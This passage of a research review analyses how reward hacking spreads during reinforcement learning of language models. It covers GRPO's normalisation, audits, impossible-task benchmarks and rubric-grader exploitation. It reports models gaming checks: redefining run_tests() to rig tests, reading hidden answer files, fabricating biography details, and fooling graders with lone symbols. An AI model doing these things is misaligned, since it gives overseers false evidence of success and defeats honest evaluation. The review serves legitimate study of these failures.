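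Clipping, another part of the algorithm, slows the growth of rare behaviour. It stops rewarding further increases in the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) once that probability has risen by a set fraction in one round of training. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.2%. *DAPO* raised the limit to 28% because the lower one was holding back unlikely tokens that might help the model explore. If an exploit depended on a single token, its probability would take about 22 rounds to grow from 1% to 50% at the maximum rate under the old limit, and 16 under the new one. The probability can exceed the limit, because training on other tokens and tasks can also raise it.

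### Leaving out the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that dividing by the standard deviation biases training towards questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), still subtracts the average reward but omits the division and a separate adjustment for response length. The table compares the two methods for a group of 16, using the formulas above and Bay and Yearick's result that the size of a group's update under Dr. GRPO is the square of its size under GRPO.

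| Accepted responses | Advantage of each, GRPO | Advantage of each, Dr. GRPO | Size of group update, GRPO | Size of group update, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A group with a lone exploit has about half the influence of an evenly split group under GRPO, and about a quarter under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division therefore roughly doubles the relative weight of a rare exploit. Dropping it does not remove the incentive, since a lone exploit still gets a larger advantage than an exploit in a group that contains several.

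Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 tasks for 150 steps to see how this affects learning. On the quarter of tasks that were hardest at the start, the average success rate reached 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Dynamic sampling was faster than either but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation contains only passes and failures, so the curves would be the same whether the passes on those hard tasks were correct answers or exploits.

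Mroueh's equations give a more extreme comparison. They describe an ideal learner that finds the best possible policy at each step, subject to a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the first GRPO step multiplies the odds of acceptance by

exp(1/(β√(*p*(1 − *p*)))).

With β = 1 and an exploit that starts at 1% on an impossible task, the acceptance rate rises to 99.6%. Without the division, the odds grow only by a factor of exp(1/β), and the rate reaches 2.7%. Real updates are much smaller than these ideal steps. With the weak penalties common in practice, both versions of the ideal learner would reach nearly 100%, so the division mainly affects how quickly the exploit spreads.

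### What happens when audits target lone exploits

If exploits gain most from groups with few passes, checking those groups first should suppress cheating most efficiently. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested this with a strict check that they assumed would take too many resources to run on every response. In their experiment on LeetCode programming problems, they started with a model that cheated in about a quarter of its training responses. They limited the check to a third of the accepted responses in each batch and gave each exploit they caught a negative reward.

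Cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs when audits started with the groups that had the fewest accepted responses. When audits covered randomly chosen groups instead, the model was still cheating in 36% to 52% of responses late in training, despite about twice as many audits.

The size of the advantage may not be the only reason that auditing groups with few passes works better. Accepted responses in those groups may also be more likely to be exploits, so each audit would catch more of them. When an exploit that the researchers caught scored the same as an ordinary failure, however, auditing the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than auditing random ones. In a group with no correct responses, that score only removes the push towards the exploit, while a negative reward pushes the model away from it. The experiment also began after cheating had become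 common, so it is better evidence of how exploits persist than of how they first spread.

### When exploits outgrow correct answers

An exploit can become more common while correct answers increase even faster. Moya and colleagues therefore study the share of accepted responses that are wrong, *q* = *p*<sub>H</sub>/*p*. To find out when this share grows, they follow the logarithm of the ratio of exploits to correct responses, *z* = log(*p*<sub>H</sub>/*p*<sub>G</sub>), which rises whenever *q* does. Its rate of change is

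d*z*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*) [(*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>G</sub>)·(*s*<sub>G</sub> − *s*<sub>N</sub>) + *q*‖*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>G</sub>‖²].

Each *s* is a direction in which the model's parameters could move. Moving along *s*<sub>G</sub> makes correct responses more probable, *s*<sub>H</sub> does the same for exploits, and *s*<sub>N</sub> for rejected responses. The share of exploits grows exactly when the sum in square brackets is positive.

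Moya and colleagues call the second term in the brackets "hack bias". Exploits contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so the update reinforces them more as they become more common. Hack bias is never negative, and it is zero only if no exploits occur or if exploits and correct responses depend on the parameters in the same way.

The first term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", measures whether a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct responses. For example, leakage would be positive if a model learned to edit files reliably and this helped it write real solutions but helped it rewrite tests even more. If learning to solve tasks favours correct responses over exploits, leakage is negative and can outweigh the hack bias.

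In the simplest case, a model chooses between one correct response, one exploit and one rejected response to a single task, and has a separate parameter for each. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2*q*, so the equation becomes

d*z*/d*t* = (1 − *p*)(*p*<sub>H</sub> − *p*<sub>G</sub>).

Training increases exploits faster than correct answers only if exploits are already more common. If 30% of responses are correct and 1% are exploits, both initially increase as rejected responses decline, but correct answers grow faster. If only 0.5% are correct, the 1% of exploits grow faster. On an impossible task, every accepted response is an exploit from the start. A rare exploit can therefore become common on hard and impossible tasks when it would not on tasks the model often solves.

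The general formula rests on the strong assumptions that the model follows the exact average gradient in tiny steps, that the grader and the mix of tasks stay fixed, and that the grader never rejects a correct response. The result also describes only a single moment, because the directions and the share of exploits change as the model learns.

The formula also limits late growth, because the factor *p*(1 − *p*) approaches zero as the overall pass rate approaches 100%. The balance between exploits and correct answers therefore changes more and more slowly. This result depends on using raw rewards and a fixed mix of tasks. GRPO's division and dynamic sampling both weaken the effect, because they give more weight to tasks where responses still differ.

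### Exploits that many tasks share

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) examines how an exploit's growth depends on how many tasks accept it. The researchers trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a grader that accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of grader errors constant. Most of their experiments used updates without GRPO's division.

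Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted responses on an average problem. This share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0% on average, but the ten runs varied widely. The median was 11%, below the starting value, and one run reached 56%. With triple the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

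The effect arises because the problems share parameters. Training on a problem whose grader accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on other problems too, while training on one whose grader rejects it makes it less likely. When each problem had its own parameters, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

In a simplified version of the analysis, an exploit becomes more common when the fraction of tasks it works on is higher than the model's average pass rate. An exploit that works on 30% of tasks would become more common until the model passed about 30% of its attempts, then decline. This is the opposite of what the saturation argument predicts.

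The objection is weaker for exploits that work on every task, such as rewriting the test file, because the pass rate cannot exceed 100%. The threshold also assumes that the model passes all tasks equally often and is equally likely to try the exploit on each. If the model learns to use an exploit mostly on tasks where it works, it will rarely be penalised for trying it on the others. The saturation argument is therefore weakest for exploits that work on only some tasks and that the model tries indiscriminately.

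### How rare can an exploit be?

Prime Intellect tested the effect of rarity directly by asking Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for using a particular word. The researchers did a separate 100-step training run for each of six words and recorded when half of the stories contained the word.

| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps to reach 50% |
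|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

When "Tuesday" initially appeared in more than about 1% of stories, each doubling of that frequency saved roughly three to five training steps. Below that, the researchers attribute most of the training time to an early search phase, in which the word seldom appears. At 0.16%, a batch of 128 stories would contain it only about once every five steps.

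All six frequencies are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the researchers sampled 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. These counts are too small to show which of the three words was rarest. The words also differ in how well they fit the story. The model could add a copper key to a forest tale without changing much else, but rewarding "Tuesday" shifted the frequency of nine other words by more than five percentage points. The slow growth of "Tuesday" may therefore reflect its poor fit as well as its rarity.

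The experiment probably makes amplification look easier than it is for most exploits, because the prompt set no other requirements. An exploit that requires several unlikely steps, or that competes with honest successes on the same task, could spread much more slowly or could become less common.

In related runs that rewarded the word "silver", Prime Intellect also measured how much the hidden reward varied within groups. The variation peaked within two steps of when the word took hold, when it appeared in 34% to 58% of responses. This matches the arithmetic of the group update, which is largest when half the responses earn the reward. The training signal for an exploit is therefore weak while the exploit is rare, and mostly gone once nearly every response contains it.

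## Do models game the grader more when tasks are harder?

In most published tests, models cheat more on harder tasks, though the size of the effect depends on the exploit and on how researchers count cheating. Some researchers varied the difficulty of tasks during training and recorded how quickly an exploit spread. Because the model starts with little or no tendency to cheat, these experiments can show what it learns from an incentive. Others gave hard or impossible tasks to models that had already been trained. Those tests measure an existing tendency, which could come from any part of a model's training.

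### A hidden bonus alongside an easy or hard task

In May 2026, Prime Intellect varied the difficulty of a writing task while offering Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a hidden bonus. The model had to write short texts that obeyed a list of formal rules. For a text on the benefits of exercise, the nine rules included exactly five sentences of 8 to 15 words each, no commas, no capital letters and at least two uses of the word "energy". A program checked the rules and calculated a visible score between 0 and 1. A response also earned a hidden score of 1 if it contained the word "silver", which the prompts never mentioned. The total reward was

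(1 − *w*) × visible score + *w* × hidden score,

where *w* is the weight of the hidden reward. The researchers kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same, but changed how many rules counted and how they combined into the visible score. Each run lasted 100 steps.

| How the visible score worked | Visible score during the run | Steps until half of the hidden reward was earned |
|---|---|---|
| All rules, with no credit unless the text passed every one | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
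| Only the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Full credit for passing any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | 0.67 → 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | 0.72 → 0.90 | 77 |

"Silver" spread fastest when the model could make no progress on the visible task, and slowest when it could still improve. As the task got harder, the spread first slowed and then sped up. It took 47 steps with one easy rule, 77 with seven rules, 58 with all the rules averaged, and 38 with all of them at once. Prime Intellect concludes that moderately difficult tasks are the most resistant to reward hacking.

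This result does not apply directly to most exploits, because the hidden reward was added to the task reward. A model that has mastered a task still gains as much from collecting a bonus, but it gains almost nothing from rigging a test. The figures of 47 and 51 steps are therefore more relevant to side rewards, such as a judging model's preference for certain phrases, than to exploits that replace a solution.

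The training algorithm could explain why a flat visible score helps the bonus. Suppose *w* is 0.2, one response in a group of 16 contains "silver", and the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the visible scores are equal, that response's advantage is 4.1 higher than the others'. If the visible scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average difference is about 2.1. Prime Intellect describes comparing responses with the group average but does not mention this division. Without it, the difference from the bonus is 0.2 in both cases, so only interference between the two kinds of learning could slow the word's spread.

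Neither version explains why "silver" spread about ten steps sooner when the visible score was stuck near 0 than when it was stuck at 1. The difference could be chance, since Prime Intellect gives one figure for each set-up and mentions no repeat runs. In another experiment in the same post, a run with no added system message took 64 steps to reach the halfway point. The post doesn't say whether that run used the average over all rules. If it did, it was a repeat of the 58-step run and took six steps longer. The gap between 38 and 77 steps is much larger, but the order of the three middle results is uncertain.

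The two runs with an improvable score also fit poorly with the idea that room for honest progress holds back the bonus. The average over all rules rose by 0.28 during training and the average over seven rules rose by 0.18, yet "silver" took hold 19 steps sooner in the run with the larger gain.

Prime Intellect then added a rule against words containing the letter "v", which "silver" breaks. The model took up the word even more readily. The researchers attribute this to the rule making the visible task harder, since many ordinary words contain a "v". The penalty may also have been too small to matter. If the visible score is an average over ten rules and *w* is 0.2, breaking one rule lowers the total score by 0.08 points, while using "silver" raises it by 0.2. A text that already breaks the rule with a word such as "have" loses no further points by adding "silver".

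Prime Intellect cites slower hacking by the three-billion-parameter version of Llama as support for its account, since a more capable model should find the same task easier. The gap was small with no system message, where the larger model reached the halfway point after 66 steps and the smaller one after 64. It was wider with other messages. With an instruction not to write about metals, the larger model took 53 steps and the smaller one 41. With permission to optimise for any scoring pattern, the larger model did not reach the halfway point within 100 steps, while the smaller one took 51.

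### Easier and harder programming problems

In the programming environment that Wong and colleagues built, the exploit works in place of a correct solution, so their results bear more directly on the argument about remaining gains. The prompt names the function that will test the code, run_tests(). If the response defines its own run_tests(), that function replaces the real tests, and incorrect code earns as much as correct code. Some of the rigged functions returned without checking anything. Others printed the results instead of comparing them with the right answers, or tested only the examples in the problem statement.

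The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on three pools of 992 LeetCode problems. At the start, 20% of its attempts succeeded on the hardest pool, 38% on the middle one and 49% on the easiest. If rigging the test always produced a pass, switching to it would at first raise the pass rate by 80 percentage points on the hardest pool and 51 on the easiest. Each experiment had ten runs of 400 steps, each with a different random seed.

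Without a monitor, exploits eventually outnumbered correct responses in all ten runs on the hardest pool and in six of the ten on the easiest. On average, cheating overtook correct responses about 70 steps later on the easiest pool than on the hardest, which is slightly more than one pass through the problems. Runs in which a monitor penalised suspected cheating followed the same pattern.

With ten runs per pool, the difference in frequency is somewhat uncertain. If difficulty had no effect, a gap this large in the same direction would still occur about 4% of the time. The evidence for the delay is stronger (reported p < 0.001), but Wong and colleagues' counting method may exaggerate the delay. They classed a model as reward hacking once exploits outnumbered correct responses. At the starting solve rates, that would require exploits in more than 20% of responses on the hardest pool and more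 than 49% on the easiest, so the same amount of cheating could count as reward hacking on the hardest pool but not on the easiest.

The researchers extended the runs on the easiest pool to 800 steps to check whether cheating had only been delayed. Neither the rate of cheating nor the rate of correct solutions on a separate set of test problems changed significantly. They did not extend the runs on the other pools.

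### What the easier pool changed

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model answers easier problems correctly more often, which stabilises its behaviour. Another possible explanation is the make-up of the pools. The hardest pool excluded problems that the model solved on all 16 preliminary attempts, the middle pool was a random sample of the whole collection, and the easiest pool contained the collection's 992 easiest problems.

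The starting solve rates allow a rough reconstruction, if the collection consisted of the hardest pool plus *S* problems that the model always solved. The average for the middle pool then implies that

(*S* + 0.20 × 992)/(*S* + 992) ≈ 0.38,

so *S* is about 290 and the collection has about 1,280 problems. One attempt at each would give about 486 correct solutions. The easiest pool alone would also give about 486 (0.49 × 992), so the 290 or so problems that it left out must have contributed almost none. Compared with the hardest pool, the easiest one had therefore swapped about 290 problems that the model almost never solved for about 290 that it always solved.

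On a problem that the model always solves, training doesn't favour an exploit that works, but it penalises one that fails. If one response replaces the tests with a faulty version that its own code cannot pass, and the other 15 responses pass, the failed response's advantage is −3.9. The added problems could therefore have discouraged the model from rewriting tests while it was still bad at it.

The problems left out of the easiest pool could matter at least as much, because training reinforces a lone exploit most strongly on problems where every honest attempt fails. Leaving out about 290 such problems would remove many of the chances for a rare exploit to spread. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test one pool that only adds solved problems and another that only removes unsolved ones.

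On either explanation, having many mastered problems did not make rigged tests more attractive. In Prime Intellect's runs, by contrast, "silver" spread sooner alongside a mastered task than alongside one the model could still improve on. This difference would be expected if mastering a task removes the reason to replace a solution but not the reason to collect a bonus.

Wong and colleagues also tried giving partial credit in proportion to the number of tests the code passed. If hard problems encourage cheating because honest attempts earn nothing for correctness, partial credit should have reduced cheating. The first 50 exploits did receive a smaller average advantage, and cheating became dominant slightly later. But the delay was not statistically significant, and the final amount of cheating hardly changed. The model could still earn full marks by rigging a test, so partial credit narrowed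 the difference in reward between cheating and honest attempts without removing it.

Difficulty also affected how well the models programmed after training. The researchers tested every pool's models on the same 238 problems, with the loophole closed. Even among runs that ended in cheating, models from the easiest pool scored about four percentage points higher than those from the hardest (p = 0.03). Cheating began later on the easiest pool, which gave these models more time for honest practice, but this probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since another 400 steps did not noticeably reduce their performance.

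Models can still learn to cheat when the pool of tasks is easier. Six of the ten runs ended in cheating, and one of Wu and Tang's two models also ended up cheating on easier problems.

### Mixed results for medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues tried easier tasks in two other environments, this time only in runs that also used a monitor. They estimated the effect of the easier tasks by restoring the harder ones and keeping their other improvements.

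In the first environment, the model answered patients' medical questions. Half of the prompts ended by suggesting a correct answer and half an incorrect one. A response earned 1 point if it agreed with a physician's answer, and 0.5 if it was wrong but agreed with the patient's suggestion. The easier pool raised the starting solve rate from 25% to 56% and helped reduce how often the model went along with an incorrect suggestion.

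In the second environment, the model wrote one-paragraph biographies of famous people. It earned points for the number of factual claims, the share a checker could confirm, and the quality of the writing. The number of claims counted double, and the model learned to invent dates, names and awards. Wong and colleagues replaced the 500 hardest of the 1,496 subjects with easier ones, which raised the average starting reward from 1.28 to 1.53. When the monitor was a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity, the easier subjects led to slightly more fabrication.

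The difference may come from how much reward the exploit gets compared with honest work. Agreeing with a mistaken patient gets half the reward of a correct answer, and rigging a programming test gets the same reward as a correct solution. In both cases, a model that can solve the task gets no extra reward by cheating.

In the biography environment, fabrication scored higher than honest work. Models trained with equal weights averaged 0.37 for detail, 0.49 for correctness and 0.54 for quality. With detail counted twice, their total is 1.77 points before a small adjustment for readability. Models that learned to fabricate averaged 0.96, 0.11 and 0.39, for a total of 2.42. An easier subject might improve the honest score, but fabrication would still score higher unless the model could supply many more true details.

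This explanation is tentative because the environments differ in many other ways and all the runs used the same model. The effect of easier subjects on fabrication was also small.

### Harder games

Roth and colleagues tested finished models on three puzzles, each with five levels of difficulty. Wordle allowed six guesses at the easiest level and two at the hardest. The Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one, went from three disks to seven. The 15-puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, went from 5 random shuffling moves to 50.

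Each game had a hidden file with the solution and a bug in its code that the models could exploit. In Wordle, for instance, the program filled out guesses that were too short with letters from the secret word. In the Tower of Hanoi, it accepted illegal moves.

Five models played ten games at each level of each puzzle, or 750 games in total. For most models and puzzles, the share of games with an exploit rose steadily with difficulty. Each rate is imprecise because it comes from only ten games. If a model's true rate is 30%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. The similar trend across most models and puzzles is stronger evidence than any single rate.

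Models may also cheat more on harder puzzles simply because those puzzles last longer. The Tower of Hanoi requires at least 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven, so a model has many more chances to look through the files or trigger the bug. It could also put a larger disk on a smaller one by mistake, which would count as an exploit, and more moves make that more likely. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that less capable models may trigger bugs by accident. Length is a less plausible explanation for Wordle, because the harder levels allow fewer guesses.

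In its reasoning, one model playing Wordle with two guesses remarked on that limit and planned to use the bug with short words. It opened a file called answer.txt before making a guess. The model was plainly looking for a way around the puzzle, but the researchers chose this example to illustrate their finding, so it does not show how common such reasoning is.

The standard prompts did not forbid the models to read other files, so some of the measured cheating may reflect uncertainty about what the rules allowed. When Roth and colleagues explicitly told the models not to exploit bugs or shortcuts, all five cheated less but did not stop completely. Raising the stakes had little effect. Claude and Gemini even cheated less when the prompt said they would be punished or replaced if they lost. This suggests that these models respond more to their chance of winning honestly than to how important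 the prompt says winning is.

Although cheating is linked to difficulty, weaker models do not necessarily cheat more. Roth and colleagues also ranked 12 models on a wider set of 21 games. Their published averages give a correlation of about 0.3 between a model's cheating rate and its win rate in games without cheating, so the stronger players cheated slightly more. Without the weakest player, Gemma-4-31B, the correlation is close to zero. A more capable model may need exploits less often but be better at finding them, and models from different developers are also trained differently.

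### Impossible programming tasks

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates impossible tasks from two existing sets of programming problems, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. LiveCodeBench contains short algorithmic exercises, while in SWE-bench a model has to repair real software projects with many files.

For the "one-off" tasks, the researchers changed the expected result in one test, for example to require the answer 3 when the description implied 2. For the "conflicting" tasks, they kept the original test and added another that required a different result for the same input. They used a language model to make the changes. On SWE-bench, they then discarded any altered task that the original repair or the unmodified code could pass.

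The standard instructions told models to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that contradicted the description. Models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. A model could pass only by violating the task description, so Zhong and colleagues counted every pass as cheating. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5 varied widely.

| Impossible tasks | Instructions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
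|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Loose | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict | 2.9% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Loose | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict, with an option to hand the task to a person | 9% |
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict | 76% |

No honest solution could pass in any of these cases, so difficulty alone cannot explain the range from 1% to 92%. Some of the variation comes from unclear instructions. The loosest prompt told the model to follow the description and also to pass all the tests. It was impossible to do both, so a model that chose to pass the tests had to break the other instruction.

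The difficulty of the exploit probably matters as well. To pass a one-off task, a program can recognise the altered input and return the result the test checks for. A conflicting task requires two different results for the same input, so the program might have to count how often the test has called it and change its answer the second time, or return an object that compares as equal to everything. GPT-5's lower rate on the conflicting version of SWE-bench is consistent with the exploit being harder. Claude models mostly edited the tests instead, which works about equally well on both versions.

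Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on the altered SWE-bench tasks, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One reason stronger models do not necessarily cheat less may be that greater ability can help them devise a working exploit, even though it cannot help them solve these tasks honestly.

The experiment does not show whether impossible tasks cause more cheating than solvable ones. A pass proves cheating only when the task is impossible, so Zhong and colleagues have no comparable rate for the original problems. Their test of repeated submissions gives some indirect evidence. Allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench problems from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting version from 33% to 38%. They suggest that models may become more inclined to cheat after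 honest attempts fail. But extra attempts also give a model more time to get an exploit working, so the increase does not prove a change in inclination.

Giving the model an acceptable way to stop had a much larger effect. When GPT-5 could flag a faulty task for a person and end the session, its cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The OpenAI models, at least, seem to have done much of their cheating because they had no other way to finish. A training run that rewards only passed tests creates a similar situation, because a model earns nothing for correctly reporting that a task is impossible.

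### Impossible tasks in developers' own evaluations

AI developers also measure how often their models cheat on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary, lists these rates for Claude Mythos Preview, whose *System Card* Anthropic published in April 2026, and for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluations were separate from the models' training environments.

| Impossible tasks | Instruction against cheating | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
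|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Programming | Yes | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | No | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Yes | 3.8% | 31.6% |

Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6 in all four comparisons, but some of the differences may be only a few attempts. The four programming rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a sample of 40 attempts per condition. With that sample size, the difference between 37.5% and 45.0% would be three attempts.

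Instructions against cheating did not always help, and on the computer tasks Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction than without it. These tasks may involve a somewhat different problem from gaming a grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 discusses reward hacking in programming separately from "overly agentic" behaviour in computer use, such as taking risky actions without first asking the user.

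These rates show that models released well after GPT-5 still tended to cheat on impossible tasks. The rates don't measure how much of that tendency came from impossible tasks in training, or how often either model would have cheated on similar tasks it could solve.

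## Does gaming grow within a run because honest gains run out?

If saturation causes gaming, exploits should start to spread when a model's honest performance levels off. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 followed training runs and compared the reward a model earned with a stricter judgement of the same responses. In most of these runs, gaming spread while the model could probably still have improved honestly.

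### Wrong credit in rubric-graded training

Many medical and scientific questions have no single correct answer that software can check. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good response, and have a language model decide which criteria each response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The grader was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the model's responses to 300 test prompts, but these grades did not affect training.

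The researchers wanted to know how much of the credit a model had just learned to earn was wrong. They call a criterion newly credited if the training grader marks it as met at one checkpoint but did not at the previous one. Their measure is

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria.

If a model gains credit for criteria worth 10 points and the whole panel rejects 4 of those points, the rate is 40%.

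| Training grader | Subject | Share of new credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

When the researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The panel also makes mistakes, but its unanimous rejections agreed fairly well with the verdicts of medical and science experts on a separate set of responses.

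The exploitation rate can rise even when the model isn't gaining wrong credit any faster. In the medical run, the rate implies 0.64 points of wrong credit for every valid point at the start and 1.86 at the end. If new wrong credit had stayed constant, a fall of about two thirds in new valid credit would explain the whole increase. The saturation argument predicts this kind of fall.

Random grading errors could also push the rate up. A criterion stops counting as newly credited once the model reliably meets it, but one that the grader credits by mistake at only some checkpoints counts again each time the mistake returns. Random errors can't be the whole explanation, though, because the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing after the panel's reward had levelled off.

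### Had the model run out of honest gains?

In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's reward peaked at step 250 of 475. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain.

The run with the stronger grader used the same starting model, prompts and settings, and its HealthBench score rose to 0.319 by step 350. The published figures imply a starting score of about 0.232. The run with the weak grader had achieved only about 70% of that improvement when its progress stopped. Honest gains were still available, so the weak grader's wrongly given credit may have caused the plateau instead of resulting from it. With only one run for each grader, some of the difference could be due to chance.

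Another test suggests the model had the knowledge to earn a much higher reward. When the researchers put the rubric in the prompt, even the untrained model earned a reward of 0.75 from the panel on medical questions, far more than any trained version earned without it. But the model might never learn to guess which criteria apply to a new question, so the highest reward it could reach in training was probably below 0.75.

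The researchers also found evidence of the plateau that does not depend on a judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measured how much the probability the model assigned to those answers fell when they removed the rubric. This drop shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, it was smallest at step 250, the same step at which the panel's reward peaked, which makes it less likely that the plateau was an artifact of the panel's scoring.

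The runs with the stronger grader may still have involved gaming, even though their exploitation rates stayed steady. The exploitation rate counts only criteria that the grader applied wrongly, so it misses cases where a model exploits gaps in the rubric itself. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding. In the medical run with the stronger grader, responses became 2.8 times as long. The panel's models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

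### A sudden break in mathematics training

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems with a two-stage grader. An answer matcher checked each answer first, then a small language model re-examined every rejection to recover correct answers the matcher had wrongly rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded responses to 1,000 training problems as a reference.

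One of the small graders was a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 20,000 grading examples. With this grader, the training reward stayed close to the reference reward for about 450 iterations and then jumped, while the reference reward eventually fell steeply. Most of the exploits were either a single character, such as "{", or a long stretch of meaningless text. The same grader failed after about 400 iterations on a second set of math problems and after about 200 on a broader set that included physics and finance.

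Honest gains may not have run out by iteration 450, even though the exploited run's sudden switch after a long period of honest improvement looks like saturation. In another DeepScaleR run with the same model, the small grader was xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference. The model's score on the AIME 2024 competition rose steadily and was still high at step 550, at 21.7%, compared with 17.8% for the best checkpoint of the exploited run. The difference is only about one of the competition's 30 problems, so it is weak evidence that the model could have learned more.

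The reward from the exploit also makes its late start hard to explain. In a separate test, single symbols and similar empty answers fooled the fine-tuned grader 29.5% of the time. At that rate, the exploit gets more reward than honest work only on problems the model solves less than about 30% of the time. The model had more of these problems early in training, so the exploit would have added the most reward then. The symbols the model found may have worked more often than this average, but they would have done so at the start as well.

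The small grader was nearly as easy to fool before fine-tuning as after. Empty answers fooled it 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8%, yet the model did not exploit it in training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model was too weak to find the flaws. This seems unlikely for exploits as simple as "{", especially since the same starting model found them in the runs with the fine-tuned grader. The model may instead have produced working exploits too rarely for training to reinforce them.

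### Why some exploits start much later than others

If the loss of honest gains determined when gaming starts, different exploits should take hold at about the same point in otherwise identical runs. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran experiments that come close to testing this. They trained Qwen3-4B with one judge that scored the quality of its responses and another that detected a particular feature. The total reward was

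quality score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus was 1 if the response had the feature and 0 otherwise. They dated the start of gaming to the step at which the total reward had clearly separated from the quality score and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses. They repeated this for 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result.

The table also gives an odds ratio, calculated over the first 60 steps, for each run in which gaming started. This is the odds that a successful response has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. A ratio below 1 means the feature appeared less often in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

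| Training set | Rewarded feature | Step at which gaming started | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly closing remarks | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words or phrases | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Fixed format | Did not start | |
| VerInstruct (instruction following) | Particular words or phrases | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
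| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Friendly closing remarks | Did not start | |

The HealthBench runs differed only in the rewarded feature, but gaming started anywhere from step 68 to step 460, or not at all. Honest progress alone cannot explain this range. The model also still had honest gains to make, since training without a bonus raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the three runs with gaming ended at 44.4, 43.2 and 36.1.

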